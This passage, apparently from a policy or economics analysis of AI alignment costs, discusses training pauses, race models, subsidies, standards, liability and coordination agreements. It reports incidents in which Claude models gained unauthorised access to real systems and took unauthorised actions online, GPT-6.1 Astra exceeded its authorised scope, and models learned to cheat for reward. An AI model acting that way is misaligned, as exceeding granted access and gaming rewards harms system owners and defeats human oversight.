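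Most of this delay came from security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and fewer standing access rights. Many jobs stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to upgraded environments. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about preparing its Astra model for release, also mentions "strengthened alignment training and thresholds". Some of the two weeks therefore counts as schedule delay from alignment, though OpenAI doesn't say how much.

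*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside evaluation environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there. That case points more directly to the model's behaviour, because a configuration error can't explain it.

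Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by 1 September. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes the training pause as plausibly much more expensive than the evaluation pause. That seems likely because models learn new skills in these environments, but Anthropic published no figure.

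These costs are hard to divide between security and alignment because both failed. No harm would have occurred if the environment had contained the models or if the models had respected their limits. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies also blamed their training environments, because models can learn to earn rewards there by cheating or causing harm.

| Event | Cost to the developer | Source of the cost |
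|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Schedule delay | Mostly security, with some alignment training |
| Anthropic's pause of cybersecurity evaluations | Delayed testing | Mostly security |
| Anthropic's pause of training environments | Schedule delay | Security and the models' behaviour |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost or postponed sales | The model's behaviour |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | None; it avoids possible future delay | A change of policy |

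Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up or postponed sales because the model wasn't aligned well enough.

In the adoption rule, most of these losses belong under G, because they came mainly from models that weren't aligned or secure enough, not from using an alignment method. A method that prevented the break-ins or kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its scope would have avoided the delay. The events are therefore evidence that the benefits of alignment can exceed its costs, but they provide almost no information about what any particular method costs.

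They are a weak test of the race models for similar reasons. Two competitors slowed down without a law requiring it, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that shared danger can support restraint. But both were responding to their own public failures, and both kept much of their work going. With Gan's value of κ, falling two weeks behind would lower a laboratory's chance of winning the prize by less than one percentage point. A company could accept that and still refuse a six-month delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cited market pressure as one influence on how long such efforts would last.

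Anthropic's policy change is better evidence about long delays. In February 2026, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Part of its stated reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), concerned what would happen if only one developer paused, which is the problem the race models describe.

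The new policy still commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the company's public list of safety goals as ambitious, though Anthropic says they are "no hard commitments". These reports and goals add to staff costs but needn't delay a release. In the same year, Anthropic gave up a promise that could have forced an open-ended delay, kept commitments that mainly require staff time, and accepted a pause of several weeks when its own models caused trouble. One company's choices can't prove that delay was the deciding factor, but they are what the adoption rule would predict for a developer that fears falling behind.

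### Remedies for each cost

Sharing data and code is the most direct way to reduce training overhead. If 20 small developers need the same $5 million dataset and training code, they can pay $250,000 each. For a developer with $10 million in yearly sales, this reduces the overhead from 50% of sales to 2.5%. Companies also have less reason to keep alignment methods secret than capability methods, and Leike argues that they should share progress in alignment freely. Each developer still needs compute to apply a method to its own model and staff time to adapt it.

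Governments could also subsidise the overhead, but Jensen and colleagues show that cheaper compute can make AI more dangerous. In their model, developers divide compute between performance and safety. Safety increases with the compute spent on it, with exponent α, and performance increases with its own compute, with exponent β. Safety also becomes harder to achieve as performance rises, at a rate θ. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, safety changes by a factor of

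c^(α − θβ)

Among identical developers, a general compute subsidy improves safety only if θ is below α/β. With α and β both at 0.5, for example, doubling all spending raises safety by 19% if θ is 0.5 and lowers it by 16% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it is free to concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. In practice, favoring one developer would also give it enormous market power.

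A subsidy for safety data, labelling or evaluation is harder to divert to capabilities work than a subsidy for compute. The tax system could subsidise this safety work. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue that tax policy can encourage safer AI at a time when companies spend very little on safety compared with capabilities (summarised in TaxProf Blog, 2025). But a tax credit would need a definition of safety spending, and the joint costs described earlier make one hard to write. For example, a company could label an ordinary reinforcement learning run as alignment work and claim the credit for the whole run.

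None of this helps much with capability loss. A free dataset won't keep customers who would leave over a 3% difference in quality. Developers can reduce the loss with better methods, which improve a safe design's performance without making it less safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this expanding the Pareto frontier. Its example is a model that writes out its reasoning, which improves performance and makes the model easier to oversee.

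Where some loss remains, a common standard can stop customers from moving to a less careful competitor. Suppose 2.5 points of the large developer's 3% loss come from customers who switch and 0.5 from people who stop using AI for the task. If every competitor has to meet the same standard and loses about as much capability, nobody gains from switching. The loss falls from $150 million to $25 million a year, even though the model is no more capable. The standard has to cover all the products customers could switch to, including foreign products and downloadable models.

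Regulation also has to require enough safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum level of safety investment and warns that a weak minimum can do harm. In Gan's model, laboratories respond by racing faster when all of them must raise safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it falls to 4.1% if the laboratories also follow a common rule on speed. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that people can respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it.

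Liability increases the benefit a developer counts when deciding whether to adopt a method. In the earlier incident example, the developer rejected a method worth $240 million because half of the saving went to other people. If victims could recover their losses in court, the developer would count the whole amount and adopt the method, as long as it could afford the damages. Liability would also raise the expected costs of a competitor that skipped the method. It works poorly for harms that nobody can trace to one model, and for catastrophes whose damages exceed the company's assets.

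One of the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed that developers set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. Members would share the cost of each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to check the others' alignment work. The expert also suggested joint safety research and minimum standards for the industry.

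Developers need to coordinate more over schedule delay than over the other costs, because what a company loses by waiting depends on whether its competitors wait too. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as when all three follow the rule. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last in the model, because each laboratory could gain by breaking it.

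Recent voluntary agreements leave this problem mostly unsolved. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development, and the heads of several competing laboratories supported him. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It could still raise spending on safety, but a company that delays a model for more alignment work has no assurance that the other five will wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

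An agreement on speed would need a way to check what companies are doing in their laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities suggests that inspectors should examine models before release, since a company that hides its progress for six months can gain a six-month lead. Gan considers a more radical alternative, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so that none can get ahead and all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, publication would take time, companies would keep some research private, and foreign competitors could use what they read.

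Another option is for the leader to share some of its technology with a competitor in exchange for the competitor leaving the race. Jensen and colleagues describe a model of this trade by Stafford and Trager, in which the leader has a reason to offer it only if the two aren't too close in capability.

Competition law could limit all of these agreements, because companies that agree to delay releases may look like a cartel. The accord's plan for regular meetings on standards may already raise this concern. US guidance calls for case-by-case review of qualifying joint ventures and standards work, based on their effects on competition. Gan would separate agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output. That distinction could be hard to maintain, since delaying a better model also protects sales of older ones.
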